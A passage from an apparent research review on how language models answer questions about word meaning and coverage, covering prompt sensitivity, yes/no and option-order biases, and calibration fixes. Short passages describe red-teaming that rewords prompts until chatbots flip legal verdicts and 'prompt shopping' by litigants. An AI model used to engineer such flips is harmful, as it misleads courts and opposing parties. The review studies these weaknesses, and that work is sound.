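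In a red-teaming exercise, a deliberate search for failures, Waldon and colleagues edited Judge Newsom's questions about "landscaping" and "physically restrained" until chatbots gave the opposite judgment. Very subtle edits were enough, of a kind that a judge might make without noticing. The researchers call this "prejudiced prompting". The exercise shows that such wordings exist for two well-known legal questions, but because the researchers chose the edits for their effect, it cannot show how often an innocent rewording would do the same.

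However, a party to a lawsuit can also choose edits for their effect. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone varies the prompt until the desired answer appears. In the insurance data, a litigant using GPT-4 and only the nine wordings could have obtained either verdict on 133 of the 138 items. On 63 of those, only one of the nine wordings gave the less common verdict. An opponent who ran the other eight would expose the prompt shopping, provided the court required the first party to disclose its prompt and model.

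Lawyers already choose the dictionary that suits them, and defenders of generative interpretation argue that a new tool only has to be harder to misuse than the old ones. That standard is fair, but a model may not meet it, because a lawyer can consult only so many dictionaries but can write new prompts almost without limit and privately discard the unhelpful answers. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025), argue more generally that using models as evidence of meaning makes a judge's own discretionary choices more prominent, although proponents hope to reduce them.

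### The optimists' evidence

Models have done much better in some experiments with legal text. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and described a situation in which that term would matter. They then asked people and models to predict what the term provided. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and experienced lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time. The models, given only the rest of the contract, were right 88 per cent of the time. Different models with different prompts consistently gave the same answer, and the results held on more than a hundred further contracts.

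Several checks suggest that the models used the contract's text as well as their general knowledge of deals. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote contracts to favour the other side, the models' predictions shifted accordingly, and when they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. They attribute about two thirds of the models' success to general expectations about such deals and one third to the contract's particular language. The models were almost always right about commercially normal terms but only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual, which was still better than every group of humans.

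The experiment addresses a real difficulty, since a hidden term has a correct answer that researchers can check. For the same reason, it provides little evidence about borderline coverage. The parties had already agreed on the hidden term, and the rest of the document contained traces of that agreement, whereas nobody has decided whether "destructive" includes overwriting a cached file. A long specification might still contain traces of what its writers would say, for instance in its rules about backups and temporary files, and the result gives some reason to think a model could detect them. One page of instructions would contain much less evidence for the model to use.

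For *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025), Eric Martínez took questions from decided American cases that turned on the ordinary or plain meaning of a text and put them, in yes/no form, to judges, lawyers, laypeople and models. GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78 per cent of the items, and on 83 per cent of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez concludes that the models tracked the lay consensus as well as judges in real cases had by relying on dictionaries and traditional rules of interpretation, but no better.

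Martínez's figures are close to the 83 per cent in the insurance experiment, and the two sides disagree mostly about the standard a model should meet. Purushothama and colleagues say that judges should hesitate to trust a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no dependable sign of when. Martínez's comparison implies that judges are wrong about as often. If so, a model adds useful evidence only where its errors differ from the judge's, and only if the judge cannot choose the prompt wording that confirms what he already thinks. Each percentage comes from a single form of question, so neither measures stability.

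Engel and McAdams (2024) argue in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* that a court learns more from a distribution of a model's replies than from its single best answer, because speakers differ about what words mean. They therefore chose GPT-3.5 Turbo over GPT-4 and ran each prompt 100 times, asking whether "vehicle" includes a bus, a bicycle, a skateboard and other objects. Their benchmark was a survey in which the legal scholar Kevin Tobia had asked more than 2,800 English speakers the same questions.

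Like Judge Newsom's thirty replies, the 100 runs measure variation under only one wording. The resulting distribution does not necessarily reflect disagreement among speakers. If a model outputs "yes" for "skateboard" in 40 of 100 runs, it has about a 40 per cent chance of producing that word, but only a survey can show whether 40 per cent of people would call a skateboard a vehicle.

Kruse (2026), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, tries to close this gap by giving GPT-4o a different demographic profile for each run, to simulate Tobia's 2,835 participants one by one. A statistical test found no significant difference between the simulated and human distributions of responses (p = 0.915). This is encouraging for one word, but it doesn't establish that the model and the participants agree on each object, because overall distributions can match even when answers about particular objects differ.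 The survey had also been public for years, so GPT-4o's training data may have included information about its results.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models' and people's answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable, a legal issue related to but distinct from what a word covers. The models' answers tended to agree with people's but often varied less. They were significantly higher or lower than people's on 19 of the questions, but the difference was extreme on only four. If the same pattern holds for word meaning, models used to simulate speakers may reproduce the majority's view while understating how many people dissent.

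### Whether the answers measure ordinary meaning

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) raise two objections to this line of work. They describe a reliability gap, because a model's answers are not always consistent or reproducible, and an epistemic gap, because even consistent answers might not measure what a court wants to know. Proponents have tried to close the second gap by pointing to the size of the training data, tests of the models' output, the persuasiveness of that output and the supposed predictability of algorithms. Grimmelmann and his co-authors reply that each defence rests on mistaken premises about models or judging. They add in a footnote that no experiment could validate the method, since "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning."

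This objection now looks too strong as a claim about every kind of legal text. Arbel and Hoffman created a ground truth for contracts by hiding terms, and a survey supplies one where the issue is how ordinary people use a word. But the objection still largely holds for the cases in which a court would want help. A court hardly needs the model if it already has a survey on "landscaping". If it has no survey, it must assume that a model that did well on "vehicle" will do as well on "landscaping". The insurance results weaken that assumption, because even the best model, under its best wording, accounted for only 60 per cent of the variation in human opinion.

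The developer with the cached file faces a different form of the epistemic gap. She needs the answer her agent gives in a test to match the interpretation it uses at work. She doesn't need to survey the public, because she is studying her own agent.

### Newer models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and most of the other models in these experiments are smaller or older than the models companies now use for serious work. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, is the most recent direct test. It followed up the insurance experiment by giving GPT-5, released in August 2025, similar items with fewer variations in wording and collecting new human judgments. According to the summary in *Prompting from the bench*, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but it still did not track human opinion well. There appears to be no comparable experiment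 on a model released in 2026, so the results on legal terms do not show how current models behave.

*Beyond Expert Benchmarks* tested three frontier models' sensitivity to wording on a related task, answering legal questions. It replaced the expert descriptions in the questions with descriptions in a layperson's words, some calm and some distressed. At least one model was almost unaffected, while the effect on others was larger and depended on the area of law. The questions have known answers, and retelling a client's story in her own words may drop or add a relevant fact, so this is a looser test than rewording a question about a single term.

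*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested how GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, applies a written safety policy when marking 200 items as safe or unsafe. When researchers ran identical prompts again, 6.3 per cent of the verdicts changed. Rewriting the policy in ways they had certified as equivalent produced no more changes than that. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 118 of the 200 verdicts, all from unsafe to safe. The model's verdicts therefore depended on what the policy required and hardly at all on its wording.

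The researchers nevertheless rate GPT-5.6 Sol as fragile, because 31 per cent of its changed verdicts occurred on clear items after a rewrite that should have made no difference. Since rewriting caused no more changes than repetition, many of those changes may be due to random variation between runs. That would be just as much of a problem for a developer, but it would need a different fix.

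## Preferences for yes or no, for a position and for a label

Some models in the insurance experiment gave the same answer for almost every claim. This is a response bias, a preference for one answer regardless of the case. A model may favour the word "yes" or "no", the option in a certain position, a particular letter, or whichever term the question names.

Suppose the developer asks "Is overwriting the cached file destructive? Answer yes or no" and the model replies "yes". The model may have judged that "destructive" applies to the overwriting. But a bias toward "yes", toward the first option in the instruction, or toward affirming the term in the question could have produced the same reply.

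### Separating the biases

Researchers tell the biases apart with crossed designs, which vary each feature of a question independently. The table shows four versions of the developer's question and the verdicts three imaginary models would give.

| Question | Thinks it destructive | Always answers "yes" | Always takes the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it destructive? Answer yes or no. | Destructive | Destructive | Destructive |
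| Is it destructive? Answer no or yes. | Destructive | Destructive | Not destructive |
| Is it non-destructive? Answer yes or no. | Destructive | Not destructive | Not destructive |
| Is it non-destructive? Answer no or yes. | Destructive | Not destructive | Destructive |

The models give the same answer to the first question but differ across all four. However, a model that always affirmed the term in the question would give the same answers as one that always said "yes". A researcher can tell those two apart by replacing yes and no with letters, so that A stands for "It is destructive" and B for "It is non-destructive", and then varying which letter goes with which statement and which statement comes first.

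Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, did both with ten frontier models and twenty moral dilemmas, asking whether the model approves of a course of action and whether it opposes it. The basic measure is the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" endorses it, minus the same probability when "no" endorses it. It is 0 for a consistent model and −1 for one that always answers "no". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off, the measure was −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" first, and the published components imply −0.49 when it listed "no" first. Half the difference between these figures is the effect of position, and their average is the effect of the word:

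position = (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21

word = (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70.

Most of the bias was therefore a preference for the word "no", and the rest was a preference for the second option. With lettered options, Sonnet 4.5 had almost no tendency to affirm or reject what the question proposed.

By contrast, GPT-5.6-Luna, running without reasoning, had a yes/no measure of −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a test that only reversed the question would have found no bias. With neutral letters, however, it preferred to affirm whatever the question proposed (+0.42), and it still did when Huang used other labels. Huang calls this preference "verdict attachment". In yes/no questions, a tendency to avoid the word "yes" could cancel it out.

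### Letters and positions

A preference for a letter can be confused with a preference for a position, because A normally comes first. In *PageRecall* (2026), a test of answering questions from scientific papers, a system chose option D for 22 of 50 questions. D was also the last option, so the count could not show whether the system favoured the letter or the position.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested twenty models to separate preference for a position from preference for a label. On 1,000 exam questions whose correct answers were evenly spread over the four letters, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6 per cent of the time and D 15.8 per cent. Moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy from 53.1 to 68.2 per cent, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2. The researchers then shuffled the letters, so that B might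 label the first option, and in another test removed them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, shuffling barely changed how much accuracy varied with which option was correct, while removing the letters cut that variation by about four fifths. Its bias therefore came mainly from the letters. Some other models still had a substantial preference for certain positions without the letters.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, found accuracy gaps of about 13 to 75 points between the best and worst orders for GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT. They picked those orders knowing the correct answers, so random reordering would produce much smaller gaps. Their explanation is more relevant to coverage judgments than the size of the gaps is. They suggest that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three options,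 and many of the questions on which answers changed had near-synonyms among the options, such as "overpriced" and "expensive". They also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered "yes" for over 94 per cent of these questions. This last result is weak evidence, since a preference for "yes" would produce it too.

Newer models are much steadier on exam questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct answer under each of the four letters in turn. When the models answered directly in English, accuracy varied by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 8.1 points for DeepSeek-V4. Asking DeepSeek-V4 to think step by step reduced its variation to 1.5 points. The variation was sometimes larger in other languages, and GPT-5.2's accuracy in Chinese varied by 20.8 points even with step-by-step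 prompting. Because the study moved letter and position together, its "position bias" includes any preference for a letter.

### Current models and opposed questions

*Same Judgment, Different Yes*, which compared opening words with whole sentences across eight models and six languages, also measured these preferences. Huang and colleagues collected 1.1 million replies about as many as 105 moral stories, ranging from acceptable acts to clear violations. They asked plain questions ("Was what Finn did wrong?"), questions that listed both terms, questions ending in "or not?", and negative questions ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). Each question had a counterpart with the opposite term, such as "right". Depending on the instructions, a model replied with a free sentence, a sentence beginning with a verdict word, a sentence beginning with yes or no, or a letter standing for a full statement such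 as "I oppose what Elsa did". Most models ran with little or no reasoning.

To separate judgment from bias, the researchers choose a reference statement, such as "it was wrong". Let q_p be the share of clear replies that assert this statement when the question names "wrong", and let q_np be the share that assert the same statement when the question names "right". Then

s = (q_p + q_np) / 2

b = (q_p − q_np) / 2,

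where s is the judgment and b is the keying bias.

Suppose that, for the cached file, 60 per cent of replies to "Is it destructive?" are yes and 80 per cent of replies to "Is it non-destructive?" are no. Both answers mean "destructive", so q_p = 0.60 and q_np = 0.80, which gives s = 0.70 and b = −0.10. The developer's best estimate is that the model leans 70 per cent towards "destructive", whereas she would have estimated 60 or 80 per cent from one question alone. The bias b also equals the average share of yes answers minus one half. Here the shares are 60 and 20 per cent, so the average is 40 per cent, ten points below half.

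The table gives results for plain questions, averaged over the six languages. The yes/no column shows b, so a negative value means a preference for "no". The other two columns come from lettered answers.

| Model | Yes over no | Second option over first | Named term over its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.12 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.07 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
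| GPT-6 luna | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.11 |
| GPT-6.1 sol | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.14 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.19 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | −0.12 | +0.12 | +0.20 |
| Average | −0.11 | +0.05 | +0.08 |

An average of −0.11 means that, across pairs of opposed questions, the models answered "yes" about 39 per cent of the time and "no" about 61 per cent. The preference for "no" appeared in all 48 combinations of model and language. Its size depended heavily on the combination, so a figure measured for a model in English does not apply to the same model in Japanese.

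Answering "no" rejects the term in the question, but when the answers were lettered, the same models favoured the statement containing that term. The answer format can therefore reverse the effect of keying. If the developer only asks "Is it destructive?", she will tend to get too few "destructive" verdicts with yes/no answers and too many with lettered answers.

Some of the preference for "no" may not be a bias, because the formulas treat the two terms as exact opposites. A harmless act may be neither wrong nor especially right, so a model can answer "no" to both without contradicting itself, as with "destructive" and "safe". The preference was stronger for acceptable acts than for violations, which fits this explanation.

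After the researchers averaged over opposed terms and option orders, the judgments mostly agreed across question forms and answer formats. The researchers compared profiles, where a profile is the list of s values that one model in one language gives to all the stories. The median correlation was at least 0.90 for every comparison except those using the opening yes or no of answers to a negative question. For example, free sentences and lettered answers correlated at 0.92, and their scores for a story differed by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

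These correlations are less reassuring for borderline cases, because any two sensible methods will agree that a cruel act is worse than a kind one, and that agreement raises the correlation. After the researchers subtracted what the models had in common, the correlation between free sentences and letters fell to 0.49. Averaging also hides large shifts in the underlying answers. Changing which term the question named moved the score for lettered answers by at least half the scale in 27 per cent of comparisons, against 8 per cent for free sentences. With lettered answers, switching to another pair of terms, such as from wrong/right to oppose/support, also changed a model's profile, though less than changing the model did. The same model's profiles for different pairs correlated at 0.82, and different models' profiles for the same pair correlated at 0.72.

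All of the stories are about moral questions, so applying the results to word meaning is an inference. "Was it wrong?" has the same form as a coverage question, and there is no obvious reason for a preference for the second option to disappear when the topic changes. But the preference for "no" varied even between acceptable and unacceptable acts, so −0.11 is a poor estimate of its size in questions about the word "destructive".

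### What "yes" means after a negative question

The opening word of a reply contradicted the rest far more often after negative questions than after plain ones, mainly because languages have two conventions for answering negative questions. Under one, "yes" affirms the term in the question, so "yes" to "Wasn't it wrong?" means it was wrong. Under the other, "yes" confirms the negative statement, so it means it wasn't wrong. Linguists usually place English in the first group and Japanese in the second, though speakers of both vary.

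Which convention the models followed depended on how the question was constructed. They followed the first convention in 97 per cent of replies to English questions like "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", but in only 22 per cent of replies to questions like "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" and 21 per cent of replies to the Chinese counterparts of "Wasn't it wrong?". The models also differed from one another when asked "Do you not oppose it?" in Japanese. Claude Opus 5 mostly used the first convention, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly used the second.

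A program that assumes one convention will therefore misread many replies. When Huang and colleagues scored the opening words by the first convention alone, the keying bias changed sign in 19 of the 48 combinations of model and language. These profiles had a correlation of 0.67 with profiles from the full sentences of the same replies, compared with 0.99 for plain questions.

This ambiguity may have affected the insurance experiment, which followed the second convention and counted "no" to "Is John not covered?" as a verdict that he was covered. Under the first convention, "no" would mean that he was not covered. The researchers read only the first token of each answer, so they had no full sentence to show which meaning applied.

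### Why studies report opposite biases

Earlier work on judgments about language found a preference for "yes". Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether 80 sentences were "grammatically correct", repeating each question ten times. Half of the sentences were correct, but 74.7 per cent of the answers were yes, ranging from 60.0 per cent for davinci2 to 89.1 per cent for its successor, davinci3. Keeping only the most common answer to each repeated question made the bias worse, raising the share of yes answers to 85.0 per cent.

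Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the models and the human participants had not done the same task. The people had pressed C for correct or N for not correct, while the models had answered freely. When Hu and colleagues gave models the C-or-N instruction, the yes-bias disappeared in all but davinci2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored better than the people. This suggests that much of the bias came from the answer format, but it does not rule out a preference for a letter or a position, since the instruction always mentioned C first.

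Hu and her colleagues also objected that the question tests both whether a model has learned grammar and whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. They preferred to compare the probabilities a model gives to a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. By that measure the models were almost always right, except on one construction that people also get wrong. The objection is sound for research on grammar, but anyone studying coverage judgments wants to know how a model applies a term like "grammatically correct".

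Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found the opposite preference, for "no". Braun tested five models for acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of content, using legal texts in three languages. The tasks included deciding whether a sentence is a definition, which is a coverage judgment. A neutral version of each question offered two descriptions, such as "Valid" or "Void", and other versions asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was. In English, GPT-4o chose the second description 37 per cent of the time in the neutral version but answered "no", which meant the same thing, 63 per cent of the time in the yes/no version. "No" also became more common for four of the five models when it signified agreement. Braun concluded that the models favoured the word "no" itself. The German and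 Polish results showed no clear pattern.

The result depends heavily on the neutral version, which nearly always listed the same description first. If the models favoured the first description, switching to yes/no questions would raise the share of "no" even without any preference for that word. Comparing the agree and disagree questions avoids relying on the neutral version. With Braun's English counts, GPT-4o asserted the first description in 42 per cent of replies when asked whether it agreed and 43 per cent when asked whether it disagreed, so b is about −0.01. For the other four models, b lies between +0.10 and +0.15, a preference for "yes". Some of them may have misread "disagree", so this calculation does not establish a yes-bias either. The same replies can therefore show a preference for "yes" or for "no", depending on the baseline.

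Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found a similar dependence on wording in 106 models. The questions asked about each option in a personal choice, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow. Models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 31 per cent when the question first mentioned both names, and rose to 71 per cent for "Should I go with Luna?" Saying yes to each name is reasonable under the last wording, since both can be good enough even though only one can be better. The bias a researcher reports would therefore depend on which wording they used.

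Other differences come from the questions and the models. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that many models lean towards "yes" or "maybe", newer ones less so, on a test where "yes" is disproportionately often correct. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate preference for "no" in every model it tested on yes/no questions, and generally less bias in larger and instruction-tuned models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) found that models tend to say "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer, and that offering "I don't know" generally reduces this. It is unclear whether borderline cases also lead models to say "no", since a model can have all the facts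 about the cached file and still have no settled answer.

### Borderline cases and reasoning models

Response biases have the most influence when a model is close to undecided. Huang first estimated each model's leaning on each dilemma from ratings on a scale, which involved no yes or no, and then compared it with the yes/no answers. The probability of endorsing an action fits the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / w)).

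Here θ is the model's leaning, from −1 to 1, and m is the strength of the bias, with a plus sign when it favours the action and a minus sign when it opposes it. The width w measures how gradually the answers change as the leaning changes. If m = 0.2 and w = 0.3, reversing the bias of a model that leans fully towards the action (θ = 1) lowers the probability only from 98 to 94 per cent. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), the same reversal lowers the probability from 66 to 34 per cent, which changes the most likely answer.

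This helps reconcile two findings about reasoning models. Li and colleagues report that models that reason at length before answering are nearly immune to position bias, but they tested the models on exam questions, where a capable model is seldom undecided. On moral dilemmas, Huang found at least one measurable bias in each of 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's yes/no measure 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, it nearly eliminated the preference for a position but left the preference for a word in place. GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to affirm the question fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as its reasoning effort increased.

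A question about the cached file is probably more like a dilemma than an exam question, because it has no agreed answer. On Huang's dilemmas, Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small biases, but it answered so decisively that the data could not establish whether those biases would stay small on a closer question.

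## Correcting answer probabilities for bias

A response bias can determine a model's answer when the model is nearly undecided, so researchers have looked for ways to correct for it. Most of their methods estimate how the model would answer with no case to judge, then adjust the probabilities of the label tokens to remove that preference, without changing the model.

### Contextual calibration

The best-known method comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which mainly tested GPT-3, a base model. Each prompt contained solved examples followed by a new item to classify. GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent among the examples, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common in its training text. These biases typically shifted all its answers in the same direction. With one prompt for film reviews, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews "positive" at the usual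 probability cut-off of 50 per cent, but raising the cut-off to 68 per cent made it right 94 per cent of the time.

They needed labelled reviews to find that cut-off. Contextual calibration estimates the shift without any labels. For the developer with the cached file, it has four steps:

1. Ask the question with "N/A" in place of the case ("Is N/A destructive?") and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Suppose yes gets 0.70 and no gets 0.30.
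2. Ask the real question. Suppose yes gets 0.65 and no gets 0.35.
3. Divide each real probability by its neutral counterpart: 0.65 / 0.70 = 0.93 for yes, and 0.35 / 0.30 = 1.17 for no.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1: 0.93 / (0.93 + 1.17) = 0.44 for yes.

The verdict changes from yes to no because the model gave "yes" a lower probability for the cached file than for a prompt containing no case. The correction is equivalent to raising the cut-off for "yes" from 0.50 to 0.70.

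For calibration, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three neutral inputs: "N/A", a placeholder for a masked word, and an empty string. Without solved examples in the prompt, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 43.9 to 73.9 per cent, but left its accuracy at deciding whether one sentence follows from another at 57.8 per cent. The gain also depended on the neutral input. On film reviews, calibrating with "the" raised accuracy from 66.5 to 69.1 per cent, while "the man." raised it to 79.4.

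### The constant-offset assumption

The assumption behind the method is easier to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Contextual calibration assumes that

observed log-odds = the model's leaning on the case + offset,

where the offset depends on the prompt but not on the case. "N/A" is supposed to have a leaning of zero, so its log-odds of 0.85 are taken as the offset. The cached file has observed log-odds of 0.62, which leaves a leaning of −0.23, or a probability of 0.44.

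Now suppose that the prompt raises the log-odds of yes by 0.85 when the case is blank, but by only 0.21 when it describes a file operation. Without this bias, the model's log-odds for the cached file would be 0.62 − 0.21 = 0.41, a probability of 0.60. Calibration still subtracts 0.85, which gives a probability of 0.44 and turns a correct yes into a wrong no. If the bias also differs between overwriting a file and deleting a database, no single offset can correct both answers.

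A model's bias can vary with the question. In the experiments on moral stories, the preference for "no" was stronger for acceptable acts than for violations. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes similar variation in classification, where a model's preference among the labels can change from one query to the next. Estimating this preference separately for every query would be more accurate but could require too much computation to be practical.

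The bias may also come from one part of the question. *Task Calibration* (2024) addresses models that decide whether one sentence follows from another by looking at only one of the two. It runs the model on each sentence alone and factors out those answers. A developer could do the same for a coverage question by asking it once without the case and once without the term. The correction would then vary with the term and the case, but the developer would have to decide how to word a question without its term.

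### Why "N/A" may not be neutral

The question "Is N/A destructive?" still contains the term "destructive", and a competent speaker could reasonably answer no, because "not applicable" doesn't destroy anything. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.10 for that reason, calibration treats this sensible answer as a bias towards "no" and raises a raw probability of 0.20 for "yes" in another case to 0.69. Even odds are also a doubtful target, because most actions of a coding agent destroy nothing, so it is reasonable for a model to favour "no" when the prompt gives no details of the action.

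Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, found a related problem in questions with two parts. If both parts are "N/A", the model may favour the answer that one follows from the other because they match. In a test of whether a sentence answers a question, contextual calibration cut the accuracy of a small version of Google's PaLM 2 from 81.2 to 56.9 per cent. The researchers report the same effect in paraphrasing and word-disambiguation tasks. Coverage questions also have two parts, a term and a case, but only one is blank.

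### Estimating the offset from real material

Domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with random words from the material under study. Fei, Hou and colleagues developed it in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) after testing an open model, GPT-J, on a collection of tweets, about half of which were hateful. GPT-J showed no preference between "neutral" and "hate" when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets.

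The method pools the words from all the unlabelled cases and randomly draws as many as an average case contains. It records the model's answer probabilities for this random text, repeats the process twenty times, and divides the real probabilities by the averages. The developer could draw her words from the agent's logs. If the model gives yes an average probability of 0.60 on the random texts, the cached file's 0.65 becomes 0.55 after the corrected probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The answer stays yes, whereas correcting with "N/A" changed it to no.

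On three collections of tweets, with no solved examples, GPT-J scored 56.0 out of 100 uncorrected, 30.9 with contextual calibration and 65.9 with domain words. The score gives each class equal weight. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 that also received task instructions scored 64.1, 56.7 and 68.1 under the same three conditions.

Domain-context calibration removes preferences caused by the material's vocabulary, along with any general preference for a label. But it treats every association between vocabulary and label as bias. If the logs are full of words like "delete" and "wipe", even a random selection of words from them is some evidence of destruction, so the correction will subtract some of the model's information about those words. It also leaves biases that depend on how the parts of a question relate to each other. In the test of whether a sentence answers a question, domain-context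 calibration cut PaLM 2's accuracy to 65.6 per cent.

In batch calibration, Zhou and colleagues run the model on a batch of real, unlabelled cases instead of artificial inputs and use its average answer as the offset. About ten cases were enough for good results. Accuracy on the question-and-sentence task rose slightly, to 82.5 per cent. They also tested the method on a benchmark closer to the study of word meaning, in which the model judges whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. PaLM 2 was right 50.7 per cent of the time without correction and no more often with the two earlier methods. Batch calibration raised this to 61.1 per cent.

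However, batch calibration assumes that the model's leanings on the cases average out to zero. If the developer's batch has average log-odds of 0.2, the cached file's corrected probability of yes is 0.60. If she adds several cases of wiped disks and dropped databases and the average rises to 1.5, the file's corrected probability falls to 0.29. The corrected verdict therefore depends on which other cases she included, which makes it a poor basis for judging how an agent interprets a rule.

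Batch calibration is safer as a diagnostic than as a fix. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) uses it only to locate a bias. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) recommends a similar check for models that give almost every item the same label. An offset fitted on a small unlabelled set can show whether such a model lacks an ability or its bias is hiding one. Some of the small models in the insurance experiment gave the same verdict on all 138 claims, so they would be good candidates for this check. If their probabilities still ranked the claims sensibly, an offset would recover some useful judgments.

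### Averaging over option orders, and PriDe

With lettered options, a researcher can cancel a model's preference for a letter or position by giving every answer each letter in turn and averaging that answer's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "destructive" a probability of 0.80 when it is option A and "non-destructive" is option B, but 0.40 when the two are swapped. The average for "destructive" is 0.60.

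This needs two runs for two options. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four runs are enough if the options rotate one place at a time, so that each answer gets every letter once. The number of runs still grows with the number of options, and Zheng and colleagues developed a method called PriDe that needs less computation. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's bias toward that letter multiplied by the probability the model would give the answer beside it without that bias.

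Averaging the logarithms of each letter's probability over all the orders cancels the model's beliefs about the answers and leaves its preference for each letter. In the example, the preference is √(0.80 × 0.60) = 0.69 for A and √(0.20 × 0.40) = 0.28 for B, or 0.71 and 0.29 after rescaling. Dividing the probabilities from the first order by these and rescaling gives "destructive" a probability of 0.62, close to the simple average. PriDe estimates the preference this way on a small share of the cases, such as 5 per cent, and applies the average to all the others. If the developer asks about another file only once and A gets 0.65, the corrected probability is 0.43.

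Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually to the model's original second choice. PriDe is therefore most likely to change borderline coverage judgments. Full averaging sometimes changed confident answers too.

Full averaging and PriDe both remove the combined effect of letter and position preferences, without separating the two. Neither corrects for a tendency to affirm whatever term the question names, or for any effect of how the question describes the case. PriDe also assumes a constant offset, because it applies one preference estimate to every case, whereas full averaging measures each case separately.

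### Different words for the same answer

Comparing the probabilities of whole words or phrases creates a further problem. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option listed is "whirlpool bath", but a model would more naturally write "bathtub". The unlisted word takes up probability that would otherwise go to the correct option, and "puddle", another option, may get a higher probability because it is a more common word.

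Their remedy uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely an answer becomes once the model has seen the question:

score = p(answer | full question) / p(answer | the last few words of the prompt).

For example, a prompt might describe the overwriting and end with "This action was". The model might then give "destructive" a probability of 0.004 and "harmless" 0.006. Given only "This action was", it might give them 0.001 and 0.003. The description makes "destructive" four times as likely and "harmless" only twice as likely, so the corrected score favors "destructive".

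On a set of school science questions with free-text options, this correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent. On yes/no questions about a passage, the largest model improved only from 62.5 to 64.0 per cent, and a smaller one fell from 58.5 to 53.5. With only two fixed answers, the formula is the same as contextual calibration with a different neutral input, so it also assumes a constant offset. A researcher can handle variants such as "yes", "Yes" and "YES" more simply by adding their probabilities.

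The score corrects for how common a word is, but "harmless" is still not an exact opposite of "destructive". Word length can also bias the score, since "non-destructive" takes more tokens than "destructive". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models favour some labels because of their length, and it adjusts for length before calibrating.

### Removing a bias and matching people

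Even with these corrections, the developer can't tell whether most people would call the overwriting destructive. A corrected probability of 0.44 means the model slightly favours "no". An unbiased model could still use the word more narrowly than people do, and the right cut-off for predicting a human majority might be 0.3 or 0.6. Finding that cut-off requires human answers, which is why the insurance study fitted its own to survey data.

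"Calibration" also has an older meaning in statistics, where a calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when its confidence is 70 per cent. Zhao and colleagues distinguish their goal from this one. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compares methods for calibrating models that flag unsafe text, in the statistical sense. Temperature scaling, the standard method, needs labelled examples, while contextual and batch calibration do not.

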